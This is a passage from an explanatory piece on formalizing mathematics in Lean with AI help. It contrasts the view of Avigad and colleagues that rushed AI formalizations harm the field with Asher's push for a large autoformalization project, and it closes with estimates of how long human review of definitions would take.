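Avigad and colleagues' main example is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formalization while the original team was still working on its own. The team found it easier to start again with AI's help than to clean up the company's code. Avigad and colleagues conclude that a "lousy formalization" of known results is worse than none.

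Their reason is that, even if people can throw the bad code away, a rushed project could remove the incentive for good work, since a student may get little credit for formalizing a theorem that an AI system has already formalized badly. Because of this worry, the organizers of Tau Ceti offer to delete their own material if it gets in the way of a student's project. Taylor, who uses AI to check theorems quickly, also thinks that human-led work to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces people to find the best way to state and prove it.

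Asher wants to formalize mathematics faster and supports Jared Duker Lichtman's call for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project modeled on the Human Genome Project. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes a $112.5 million contest among mathematics institutes to complete the formalization within five years.

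The best argument for speed is that new theorems depend on old ones. A formal version of OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture took about 33,000 lines when it assumed two known results from number theory. A version that assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms took 1.2 million lines. Each group now formalizes such background for itself, often in a form that others can't use, and Asher wants that work to be done only once.

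The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Asher also wants an open library that defines each concept once and links its statements to the literature, and admits that the code for Fermat's Last Theorem would be hard to build on. They disagree mainly over how far human review should slow the work.

Tau Ceti limits each contribution to 3,000 added lines. If experts spent an hour on every contribution of that size, they would need roughly 2,000 working years to review 10 billion lines. Reading only the definitions would take far less time. The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem take up 5,600 of some 43 million lines. In the same proportion, 10 billion lines would include about 1.3 million lines of definitions, which people could read in about 13 working years at a line a minute. The true figure would be higher, because people rely on many more statements in a library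 meant for reuse than one final theorem. Even so, experts could probably review the definitions and main statements without delaying the work for long, if they left the proofs to the kernel.
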